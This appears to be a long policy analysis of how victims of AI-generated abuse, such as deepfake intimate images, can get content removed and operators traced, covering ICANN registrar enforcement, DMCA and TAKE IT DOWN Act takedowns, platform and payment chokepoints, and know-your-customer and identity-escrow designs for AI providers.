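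ICANN has enforced that older duty. In January 2026 it issued a breach notice over a failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. The nurse could remind the registrar of this duty, but it doesn't require the registrar to switch off the site.

### ICANN's enforcement

ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months of enforcing its DNS abuse requirements and issued one breach notice to a registrar and one to a registry, according to its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). By 5 December 2025 it had opened 463 investigations and issued four breach notices. After two years it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which helped to stop more than 25,000 abusive domains, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar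 NiceNIC.

For comparison, security blocklists had flagged about 8.5 million of the generic domains registered in 2025 alone. The 25,000 domains equal about 0.3% of that, though the comparison is rough because blocklists also cover scams outside ICANN's definition.

ICANN argues that it achieves more by making companies fix their procedures than through individual cases. In one example, a registry that received a breach notice built new systems, which caught more than 450,000 malicious domains within a few months. ICANN's individual cases had dealt with about a twentieth of that number by December 2025.

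ICANN (2026) closed about 14,000 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026 and raised only 475 of them, or 3.4%, with the registrar. It classed the rest as invalid or out of scope. Excluding May 2026, when it closed 6,000 invalid complaints, the share raised with the registrar was about 5%.

ICANN rejects some complaints as "invalid" because the domain name has already been suspended, which is what the complainant wanted. This made up about 45% of the reasons for rejecting phishing complaints in the year to May 2026 (ICANN, 2026). Another 41% were that the complainant had shown no evidence of reporting the name to the registrar or registry. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN on the same day, before the registrars could have investigated. Anyone using this route should report to the registrar first, keep a copy of the report and allow the registrar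 a reasonable time to respond.

The results are better once ICANN takes up a complaint. Of 202 phishing cases it resolved with registrars that year, the registrar had suspended the name in 136. In 44 others, the registrar did not have actionable evidence of abuse.

ICANN has been reluctant to use its strongest penalties for abuse. It sent no suspension or termination notices under the DNS abuse rules between June 2025 and May 2026. *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) records that in April 2026 alone it sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees. ICANN's staff say companies fix most problems before a public notice is necessary. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it because ICANN doesn't name the companies at that stage.

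### Half the blocklisted names at five registrars

Interisle, the consulting group that measured the disappearance of Whois data, found in *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) that five registrars sold half of the generic domains created in 2025 that later appeared on blocklists. Rose and Aaron's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026) gave ICANN's board the counts for each registrar. The table shows those five registrars and NiceNIC, which had the highest share of its own domains blocklisted.

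| Registrar | New generic domains, 2025 | On a blocklist by 30 April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 12.4 million | 587,000 | 4.7% |
| Namecheap | 10.2 million | 817,000 | 8.0% |
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 1,029,000 | 21.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.0 million | 621,000 | 20.5% |
| Gname | 2.5 million | 998,000 | 40.2% |
| NiceNIC | 180,000 | 158,000 | 87.6% |

Registrar size explains part of this concentration. The five registrars that sold the most blocklisted names also sold about 39% of all new names, and GoDaddy is among them mainly because it is the biggest registrar. Dynadot, NameSilo and Gname are overrepresented, since together they sold about 12% of new names but about 33% of the blocklisted ones.

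If a penalty had cut the blocklisted share of those three registrars' sales to GoDaddy's 4.7%, they would have sold about 490,000 blocklisted names instead of 2.65 million, and the total for the whole market would have fallen by more than a quarter. A universal duty, by contrast, covers more than 3,000 accredited registrars, most of which sell few bad names. Such a duty has existed since April 2024, but ICANN lacks the staff and the information to check everyone's compliance.

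Penalties would also change the incentives where registrars have the least reason to act on abuse. Rose and Aaron point out that criminals buy in bulk and buy repeatedly, while the victims bear the losses. A registrar may therefore lose money by turning criminals away. A fine or the threat of losing accreditation would make tolerating them more expensive.

Some criminals would move to other registrars, as spammers moved from .cn to .ru, so the reduction would be smaller than a quarter. The penalty would also have to apply to the whole corporate group, because Gname's group holds 501 separate accreditations and could shift sales between them. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains*, which uses a different data source, reports a similar concentration in early 2026. Four registrars accounted for more than a third of the domains that attackers had registered,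 and ten accounted for nearly 60%.

ICANN seems to be moving towards this approach. In July 2025 it began auditing the registrars with the highest concentrations of reported abuse, and it was still reviewing their answers in April 2026. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes a plan to look for failures that complaints and audits miss.

### One report, one name

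A registrar can respond quickly to abuse reports and still sell mostly to criminals. NiceNIC (2026) says that in April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains, responded in two days on average and paused 79.1% of the domains. Yet 87.6% of its 2025 registrations were on blocklists, and pausing domains one at a time doesn't stop the same customers from buying more.

Interisle's case studies show the same weakness. FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure to online scammers, registered much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. The United States sanctioned it in May 2025, but it went on to register thousands more .loan names, some through American registrars. Of nearly 77,000 blocklisted .loan names, about 7% were gone within a year of registration. Rose and Aaron found almost 32,000 more names that matched FUNNULL's and other abusers' patterns but weren't on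 any blocklist, and no registrar had suspended any of them.

ICANN's community is working on a rule that would make registrars check a reported customer's other domains. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), the group drafting it hopes to publish an initial report by February 2027. A registrar wouldn't need the customer's real name for this check, because it can compare payment details, IP addresses and registration times. An identity check would still help if it stopped the customer from opening a new account at the same company.

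Punktum dk, the registry for .dk domain names, handles abuse customer by customer. In 2025 it contacted 953 holders of misused names, as well as their hosts or registrars, and it says the abuse usually stopped or the site closed soon afterwards. It received 120 formal complaints that year and suspended 12 names, nine of them because the holder's contact details were inaccurate.

The Danish approach depends on low numbers. Gname would have to contact the holders of nearly a million blocklisted names from 2025 alone.

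### Reports to AI companies

OpenAI has a web form for reporting harmful content, and Anthropic takes reports by email. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have abuse forms for the sites and servers they host. A reporter who gets no answer from a domain registrar can complain to ICANN, which has a contract with the registrar, but model providers and hosts have no equivalent body.

In the nurse's case, probably no model provider has an account to ban, so the useful places to report the abuse are the host and the companies around it.

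Most public information about bans comes from the companies' own threat reports. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a tool to detect similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

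These accounts are useful, but they cover only cases that the companies chose to publish. They mostly concern spies, organised fraud and propaganda, and they don't give the number of reports from outsiders or the share that led to a ban. ICANN at least publishes monthly figures for registrars, though they are poor. A victim of harassment can't tell from a threat report whether writing to the company is worth the effort.

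A banned user may come back under another account. The resellers in Anthropic's distillation case replaced each banned account with a new one. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent content and did not tell the police. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later disclosed that the user had opened a second account after the ban. An identity check on every account might have blocked the second one, though the person could still have gone to another company.

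A banned customer can easily move to a competitor. James Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, so a ban from one would have left him the others. AI companies share some technical signs of abuse, and tips from other companies helped Anthropic trace the distillation accounts. But no public rule requires a company to refuse a customer whom another has banned.

Companies can share a list of banned people only if they have verified who those people are, which may be one of the stronger arguments for identity checks. But a shared list would also be dangerous, because someone banned by mistake would lose access to every major model at once. They might also get little explanation, like the Russian passport holder who lost a Claude account after an identity check. To be defensible, the list would have to be limited to serious, documented abuse, and someone outside the companies would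 have to decide appeals.

### Whether a company has to reply

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people who report abuse their strongest legal right to a reply. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report specific illegal content electronically. The host must confirm receipt, decide promptly and carefully, and tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge the decision. This applies to hosts outside the EU that offer services there, including companies that rent out servers. Article 16 doesn't require the host to tell the reporter who the customer is.

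Article 16 doesn't apply to registrars and delivery networks, because the Act treats them as companies that merely pass on or temporarily store information. The nurse might be entitled to a reasoned answer from the site's host but not from Namecheap or Cloudflare, the two suppliers she can most easily identify.

It is less clear whether the duty covers model providers. A hosting service stores information that a user supplied, at the user's request. A saved chat or a public gallery of generated pictures may fit that description, but an API response kept for 30 days only to check for abuse probably doesn't. According to an analysis of the EU's AI Act that Ansari cites, the Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models but leaves largely unsettled who is responsible for harms when the models are used.

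US law places no general duty on companies to answer outside reports of abuse. Companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The person who first told the company has no right to learn the outcome.

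## Removing material when the deployer cannot be found

Copyright owners are in a better position, because since 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has given American companies a strong reason to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains, even if no one knows who posted it. People whose intimate images are online have also used this procedure for years, and in 2025 Congress passed a removal rule meant for them.

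### How a copyright notice works

A company that stores other people's files can be liable when those files infringe copyright. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives the company a safe harbour from damages if it names an agent to receive complaints, has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and removes infringing material "expeditiously" once it receives a proper notice. Search engines get similar protection if they remove links to infringing material.

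The sender of a takedown notice must sign it, identify the copyrighted work, say where the infringing copy is, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they own the right or act for the owner. The notice doesn't need to name the person who posted the copy, because the company only has to find the file. The company removes the file to protect itself from liability, so a notice can work even if the poster is anonymous or abroad.

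The poster can object with a counter-notice, which must include a name, address and phone number, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to be sued in a US federal court. The company forwards this to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has gone to court. An anonymous poster must therefore either leave the file down or give the victim an address for serving a lawsuit. Some will lie, since the company has no duty to check the name. The nurse would then have about two weeks to find a lawyer and sue before the picture came back.

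Victims also give up some privacy. The social network X passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the material, which is dangerous if that person is a violent former partner. Only the copyright owner can send a notice, which usually excludes a woman whose partner filmed her. The headteacher could use the procedure only if he owned the copyright in a photograph used to make the picture of him taking a bribe.

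### Fifty pictures on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the legal backing of a removal request matters. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image tools to check that none resembled a real person. They posted 50 copies on X from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and, in similar wording, the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

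X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the others in the three weeks the researchers watched. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the copyright group's pictures and took no action against the other five.

In the copyright group, X removed all the reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, so the researchers may have seen only about five separate decisions, not one per picture. Even so, if the two kinds of report worked equally well, five removals out of five in one group and none out of five in the other would happen by chance only once in 252 times.

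X also required an official ID from people reporting non-consensual nudity but not from people reporting copyright infringement. It may have ignored some reports because the women pictured did not exist. The posts averaged eight views, so X might have reacted differently to a picture that thousands of people were sharing.

Still, X had a legal reason to treat the two groups differently. Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post, but not from copyright claims. In 2024, X therefore risked damages for ignoring a copyright notice but very little for ignoring the other kind of report.

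X also seems to have checked very little. The copyright notices came from fictional people at randomly chosen addresses who claimed to own AI-generated pictures. When an early test notice was too short, X asked for more information and accepted the longer version. Someone could probably use false notices in the same way to get a rival's genuine photographs removed.

### Slower removal elsewhere

Unlike X, which is a large American company with lawyers, many of the sites that victims complain about are small and based outside the United States. For *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, an archive of takedown notices at Harvard. They used these notices, which were sent between 2012 and 2024 and listed over 85 million web addresses, to study trends. To measure removal, they followed 1,564 recent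 notices covering 70,502 addresses for up to 61 days.

Only 4% of the pages were gone within 48 hours, and 47% by the end of the study. Google delisted about a tenth of the addresses within 48 hours, half within 11 to 12 days, and nearly all by the end.

Most of these notices came from adult performers or their agents, who were protecting material they sell. Of the 1,564 notices, 50 concerned private images. Google delisted 87% of the addresses in those notices within a week, compared with 31% of the addresses in the commercial ones. With only 50 private notices, a few that listed many addresses could have shaped the result.

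The 47% figure shows that a victim who has complained to Google will often find the page still up two months later, but it doesn't measure how well website hosts obey the law. Lumen mostly receives notices that large companies such as Google choose to share, and the researchers could not see whether the senders had also complained to the sites, so some hosts may never have received a complaint.

For private images, 13 sites received the most complaints and had the most reported addresses. All but one were small by the standards of the adult industry, though each had between 1.6 million and 55 million visitors a month. Ten of the 13 offered a way to request removal on copyright grounds, but having an online form doesn't prove that anyone reads the requests.

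In 2008 the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton offered an explanation for such differences in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, which compared how long various kinds of illegal site stayed online. Phishing sites lasted a few hours on average once the impersonated bank knew about them, because banks paid specialists to get them removed. Sites showing child sexual abuse, which is illegal almost everywhere, lasted about a month on average. Hotlines and police forces tended to pass reports to their counterparts in the host's country instead of contacting the host directly. Moore and Clayton concluded that the speed of removal depends more on the requester's motivation than on the legal penalties or the operators' tricks for staying online.

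The figures are nearly twenty years old, but the explanation fits the later evidence. The nurse is as motivated as a bank to get the material removed, but she has no staff to do it. A helpline that keeps sending removal requests for thousands of victims could do for her what the banks' contractors do for banks.

### Mistaken and dishonest notices

A procedure that removes material without finding the poster will also remove some material that should have stayed up. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) measured how often copyright notices looked faulty. They had law graduates read a random sample drawn from more than 108 million requests, most of them sent to Google's web search over six months. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the targeted material didn't match the work the sender claimed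 to own, which suggests about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set.

These senders were mostly companies using automated searches. In a second sample, of notices sent to Google's image search, individuals and small businesses were more common, and 70% of the requests raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of that sample, and Urban and colleagues judged all of that person's requests likely to be invalid. Of the other requests, about 36% were questionable.

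"Questionable" notices include not only wrong ones but also those that might have failed if someone had raised a defence such as fair use. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* rightly objects that the press applied the 30% figure to all takedown requests, although the sample consists mainly of notices to Google. Google also helped to pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues say that it had no influence on the design and did not see the results before publication.

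Counter-notices are meant to correct mistaken removals, but the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed described them as impractical and rarely used. Someone who posted a lawful parody under a pseudonym may well give it up rather than send a home address to the company that complained.

### The 48-hour rule

Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for them, can ask a platform to remove it even if they don't own the copyright. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

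The duty applies to websites and apps open to the public that mainly host what their users post, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and internet access providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
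|---|---|---|
| Who can send one | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown, or someone they authorise |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Copies | Those the notice identifies | Known identical copies as well |
| Poster's right to object | Counter-notice | No procedure |
| Penalty for a false request | Damages, if the sender knew it was false | None in the removal rules |
| If the company ignores it | The owner can sue the company | The FTC can seek penalties |

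The rule on copies fixes a weakness that the X audit exposed. In a pretest, Qiwei and colleagues reported one copy of a picture, and X left up the others, even those on the same account. The FTC tells platforms that victims need not report each duplicate. It also suggests that platforms keep hashes of removed images to stop people from reposting them, and share the hashes through services such as StopNCII.org so other companies can block the images too.

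Companies use perceptual hashes, which, unlike ordinary hashes, stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Qiwei and colleagues point out that people can still edit a picture enough to avoid a match. The edited picture is also no longer an identical copy, so the nurse has to find it and send another request.

Her case is harder because her picture is in a messaging group. The FTC (2026) counts messaging services among the covered platforms, and the Act doesn't exempt encrypted ones. But a company that can't read its users' messages can't search them for copies. It may be able to act on the message she reports, but it can't reach copies that group members have saved.

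Even the scope of the removal duty is open to argument. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal rules mention only the first. A court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes. It could also conclude that they do, since the Act describes a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC takes the second view, which is the more natural one given why Congress passed the law. Platforms might also argue that Section 230 still protects them, because the Act doesn't address the conflict between the two laws.

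### Warning letters

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no way to receive them.

On 20 May FTC staff wrote to twelve nudify services, telling the operators to comply immediately or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). The demand was limited. In the FTC (2026) template for the letter, staff said they had reason to believe that the service was a covered platform and had failed to give people a way to request removal. They asked for a reply within 48 hours and added that the letter was not a formal finding.

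The letter didn't tell the services to stop undressing people in photographs, so an operator could resolve the complaint by adding a removal form and keep selling the pictures. Many customers also download the result and post it elsewhere, in which case the nudify site may have nothing to remove. Staff reminded recipients that other laws apply, and cited a 2018 case in which the FTC alleged that publishing people's intimate images without consent was itself an unfair practice. That theory could cover more conduct than the removal rules, but nobody can collect a penalty from an operator known only by an email address.

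By September the FTC had published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for victims whose platforms had missed the 48-hour deadline. Complaints will reveal some failures, but only people who know about the rule will complain. Repeating the X audit on a range of sites would be a better test, because the researchers would know how many requests they had sent and when.

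### Free speech and the short deadline

Critics of the Act argue that platforms will remove lawful images, and that the people who posted them cannot challenge the decision. Platforms do have a financial incentive to remove them. Suppose a platform thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a request is valid, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the FTC would penalise it for wrongly refusing. The expected penalty for refusing is 0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $53. Removing the image costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects good-faith removals when the publication appeared unlawful. Paying someone to investigate the request might cost more than $53, so many platforms will remove the image without investigating.

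Adult performers who publish their own pictures are the most obvious people at risk of wrongful removal, since a hostile former partner or a competitor could send removal requests in their name. The same method could be used to remove photographs of a politician's misconduct. A moderator can see that a picture is intimate but not whether the person in it consented.

Supporters reasonably reply that intimate pictures of private people seldom contribute to public debate, and that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws that make it a crime to publish them without consent. But the Congressional Research Service points out that those laws impose no similar duty to remove material. Prosecutors in a criminal case must also prove what the defendant knew before anyone is punished, while a platform has two days to decide whether to remove a picture, based on one person's word.

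Quick removal matters because most viewers see a picture soon after it is posted. Qiwei and colleagues cite research suggesting that online information often reaches saturation within about 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the deadline may act after most viewers have seen the picture. They propose hiding a reported picture while someone reviews the claim. This would give the victim immediate relief, though a false claim would keep the poster's picture hidden for a few days.

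Congress could adopt that idea, and add a right to object and a penalty for knowingly false requests, without lengthening the deadline. The platform should also withhold the victim's contact details from the poster. X, by contrast, passes on the contact details of people who send copyright notices. Performers would usually have records showing they had agreed to publication, but an anonymous poster of the nurse's picture would have none.

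### Banning the tool

A rented chip that takes three seconds to make a picture could make 57,600 in the 48 hours that a platform has to remove one. Some governments have therefore targeted the tools that make the pictures. An EU ban on AI nudification apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. Lawmakers had added the ban to the EU's AI Act by amendment earlier that year. The Act's fines for prohibited practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

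An operator hiding behind a company in Belize has little to fear from a fine, for the same reasons that San Francisco has struggled to collect from defendants abroad. The ban may be more useful against the operator's suppliers. The Digital Services Act treats information connected with an illegal service as illegal content, so a victim should now be able to send a host a formal notice about the nudify site itself. The host must then tell her its decision. Before the ban, she might have had to argue that offering the tool was unlawful in her country.

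Drafting such a ban is difficult because general image editors can also undress people. Minnesota passed its own law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun these apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A ban limited to services that advertise undressing would be easier to defend in court, but services could evade it more easily by changing their advertisements.

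### Where a request does the most

A victim with one picture to remove should usually start with the platform showing it, then go to the search engines. Search engines help most when a site ignores requests, because they can delist a page without the site's cooperation. In the Lumen data, Google had delisted 87% of the private addresses within a week, while 39% of those pages were still up after 50 days. Delisting matters a great deal to someone whose employer might search for her name, but it hardly helps the nurse while her picture stays in a private group. The Take It Down Act probably doesn't cover search results, since a search engine is not mainly a forum for its users' posts, but Google accepts requests to delist fake explicit images under its own policy.

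If the aim is to stop the tool, the companies that provide services to it are better targets. When a site exists mainly for abuse, it is worth asking its host to shut down the server, because that stops every customer at once, though perhaps only until the operator rents another. MrDeepfakes closed for good after losing an important service provider.

App stores have more power over tools that depend on them. Most people find apps through Apple's and Google's stores, so removing an app cuts off most of its new customers. The store can also close the developer's account and refuse to reopen it. But copies already on people's phones may keep working, and a tool that also runs in a browser loses much less.

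Payment companies may have the most influence over tools that charge users, because replacing a bank is much harder than replacing a server. For the 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. The sellers used a great many domain names and servers, but a handful of banks handled 95% of the sales.

Even large sites respond to pressure from payment companies. In December 2020 Mastercard and Visa stopped processing card payments on Pornhub over illegal videos, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. Many performers who had done nothing wrong lost income when card payments stopped. Pornhub had a large legitimate business to protect, while nudify sites such as Clothoff have less to lose. They also disguise their sales, so a payment company has to find their accounts before it can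 close them.

App stores, hosting companies and payment processors can do little about someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer and posts the pictures for free, because there is no app to remove, no rented server to shut down and no payment to stop. The victim is left asking platforms to take down the pictures one at a time.

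## Designing a know-your-customer duty and estimating what it would close

A know-your-customer duty could help victims and police more than repeated takedown requests would. How much more depends on design choices, starting with which companies it covers.

### Which companies the duty covers

Since January 2023, China's rules on AI-made media have required providers to verify users' real identities. Providers can do this with a mobile number, because Chinese carriers register numbers to named people. The United States and the European Union have no general equivalent for model access.

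Model providers are the easiest companies to cover because they are few and already hold the request logs. Ansari notes that their existing account checks fall short of full KYC. But a duty on model providers alone would miss the operator in the nurse's case, who probably runs an open-weight model on a rented chip.

A duty on companies that rent out AI chips would reach that operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates know-your-customer checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new research. Coordination is harder, because a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others or go abroad. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an earlier judgement that identity checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules, and add that nobody has studied the legal and commercial feasibility in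 depth. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing.

Exempting small companies would leave a gap, because a deployer who needs one chip can rent it from the smallest seller. Set-up costs weigh most heavily on small companies, so it would be better to let them buy the check from a specialist, or accept one that the customer has already passed elsewhere.

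### What triggers a check

Checking every account is the only trigger that would have linked a name to the fake picture of the headteacher, but it also affects the most innocent people. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe what people could lose if the law forced everyone to identify themselves. For example, an AI agent can buy a book on a stigmatised subject with a single-use card and send it to a parcel locker, so the shop can't set its price by the buyer's postcode or presumed race. They concede that the same anonymity would leave a victim of discrimination with no evidence. A sealed record at the model provider would preserve most of the buyer's protection, because the shop still wouldn't learn who the buyer was.

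A KYC duty triggered by volume covers only heavy users. A safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a promise of KYC screening for users with "high output needs". The equivalent for rented chips is a compute threshold. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), cloud companies would verify customers above a set level, log their use by name and compare them with global watchlists. That could help stop someone from training a dangerous model, but a nudify site would stay far below any such threshold.

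Requiring customer checks based on what a model can do suits skills that few people need. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for models that are good at cybersecurity. A company applies for access, and the developer or a third party checks its legal status, its security practices and sometimes the backgrounds of its staff. Approved users then log in with hardware keys. The same process wouldn't work for photo editing, which millions of people do for harmless reasons.

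A complaint can also trigger an identity check. Nearly all customers would avoid the check, but a deployer who is asked for identification can abandon the account, so the seller is more likely to close the account than to learn who the deployer is.

A sensible law would combine these triggers. Every account would face a light check, and sellers would ask for documents when a customer wants a rare and dangerous capability or when someone makes a credible complaint.

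### How strong the check is

The light check has to do more than confirm an email address or phone number, because *INFERMAL*, the study of phishing domains, found that this made no clear difference to the odds of abuse. Requiring a bank card in the customer's own name is probably the cheapest useful option, because a court can trace the card to the bank. Where a national electronic login exists, as in Denmark, it is stronger and costs the seller little. Customers who have neither would need to show an identity document.

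Even a strong check can identify the wrong person, such as someone paid to open an account for someone else. Asking for more documents at sign-up doesn't help, because the stand-in's documents are genuine. Repeating the check when the account starts being used differently would be more useful, for example when its traffic suddenly comes from another country.

### Keeping the name hidden until a court asks

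In the simplest arrangement, the seller holds the customer's name, but a break-in or a careless employee can then expose it along with everything the customer typed. Several designs keep the name separate from what the customer typed.

In the most practical design, the customer proves who they are to an independent identity company, which keeps the name on file. It gives the model provider only a random reference number and confirmation that the check succeeded. If a court later orders disclosure, the provider hands over the reference number and the identity company looks up the name. A thief who breaks into the provider's systems gets the prompts without the names.

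China has built a state-run identity system for AI agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's face and identity once, then passes a reference number to the State Information Center, a government data agency. The center links that number to the owner's agents but doesn't learn the owner's name, and the ministry doesn't learn which agents the owner has. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to order the center to disclose the number, then order the ministry to identify the owner from it.

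He and colleagues, who work for the agencies and a company in the field, described the system as built, voluntary and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. They acknowledged its main weakness, which is that both halves belong to one state and only law and procedure keep them apart. A government able to compel both bodies can therefore identify anyone.

Cryptography could make the separation harder to override. In a threshold scheme, several bodies each hold part of a key, and a set number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. If the law required three of five, a ministry that controlled two could not identify anyone alone. He and colleagues accept that this protects better against abuse, but note that a state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway, and that lawful traces would fail whenever too few keyholders were available. The mathematics is mature, but a national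 system is still a proposal.

Other designs leave the information with the user. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, lets people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing their other details. He and colleagues object that users can choose to reveal nothing, and that a court has no built-in way to get the information if they refuse. A wallet would therefore help with tracing only if it also deposited the user's name under seal somewhere.

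Personhood credentials are more private still. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood credentials* as a way to tell real people from AI online. A trusted issuer confirms that someone is a real person, who can then prove this to any website without disclosing personal information (*Personhood Credentials*, 2025). If each person could use only one credential per service, resellers would struggle to open accounts in bulk. But the design deliberately prevents anyone from tracing the person behind an account.

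According to He and colleagues, the choice between these designs depends on whether companies or the state are the greater threat to privacy. They argue that escrow with the state makes sense in the first case, and that people should hold their own credentials in the second. They advise against any escrow if the courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing. They apply this test to China's system but leave lawyers to decide whether it passes.

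### Registering AI agents

Agents add another difficulty, because one owner can run many of them and each can deal with strangers on its own. China is furthest ahead here too. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that the country released seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves and work together. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the authorities also plan a national platform to give agents digital IDs so that people can trace them.

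In the United States, the leading proposals come from academics. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Each action would carry a digital certificate unique to the company, so anyone harmed could trace the owners. If an action lacked the certificate, the law would treat the company as not having acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that enough owners would sign up voluntarily. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a decentralised alternative, in which an agent has a separate profile for each field it works in and shows only the details a task requires. Anyone could check the agent's signature without contacting its owner.

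Registration works when the other party has a reason to insist on it. A bank can refuse an agent that has no certificate. GitHub could have done the same to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but the operator could have passed it off as a human user. Registration would not help the nurse, because nobody in the messaging group dealt with an agent.

### Resellers, storage and access

The duty should cover authorised resellers and apps as well as the original seller. Each authorised reseller or app would keep records that connect each request to a user, and the original seller would be responsible for any authorised reseller that kept none, much as registrars are responsible for their resellers. The duty would be harder to enforce against unauthorised resellers, and stricter checks could send them more business. Zhang and colleagues attribute this shadow market partly to regional restrictions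 and partly to prices that individual researchers and students can't afford. Cheaper access for students would draw some honest customers away from it.

US banks must keep identity information for five years after an account closes, but a similar rule for AI providers would not help an investigator if the provider had already deleted its request logs. The law should also make providers keep the short list of content numbers and accounts suggested earlier for at least six months, which is the minimum China sets for content without a visible label. Keeping everyone's prompts for that long would be harder to justify. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store everybody's connection records for between six months and two years.

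Police, courts and the small tribunal suggested earlier to handle victims' requests should be able to obtain a name, and the law should limit how they use it. Otherwise governments will find other uses for a database of verified AI users, as the June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals from two Claude models suggests. A later legislature could remove the limit, which is a good reason to collect less data.

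### Intermediaries that skip the checks

A know-your-customer duty won't work if sellers don't carry out the checks. The best evidence on whether they would comes from firms that set up companies for other people. An international standard requires that authorities be able to find the real owner of any company, which in practice means these firms must identify their customers.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and what identity documents they would need. They counted a reply as compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

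Of the replies, 48% did not meet that standard, and 22% asked for no identification. One provider had explained in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given". Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents.

Findley and colleagues also varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behaviour. Mentioning the rules, or the penalties for breaking them, did not make firms more careful. Offering to pay a premium for confidentiality made them less careful, and the share of enquiries that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

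Emails show only what a firm said it would require, and some might have asked for more before completing a sale. Many firms also broke no domestic law, since the United States and many other countries did not license or regulate them. But several countries that did regulate them had near-perfect records.

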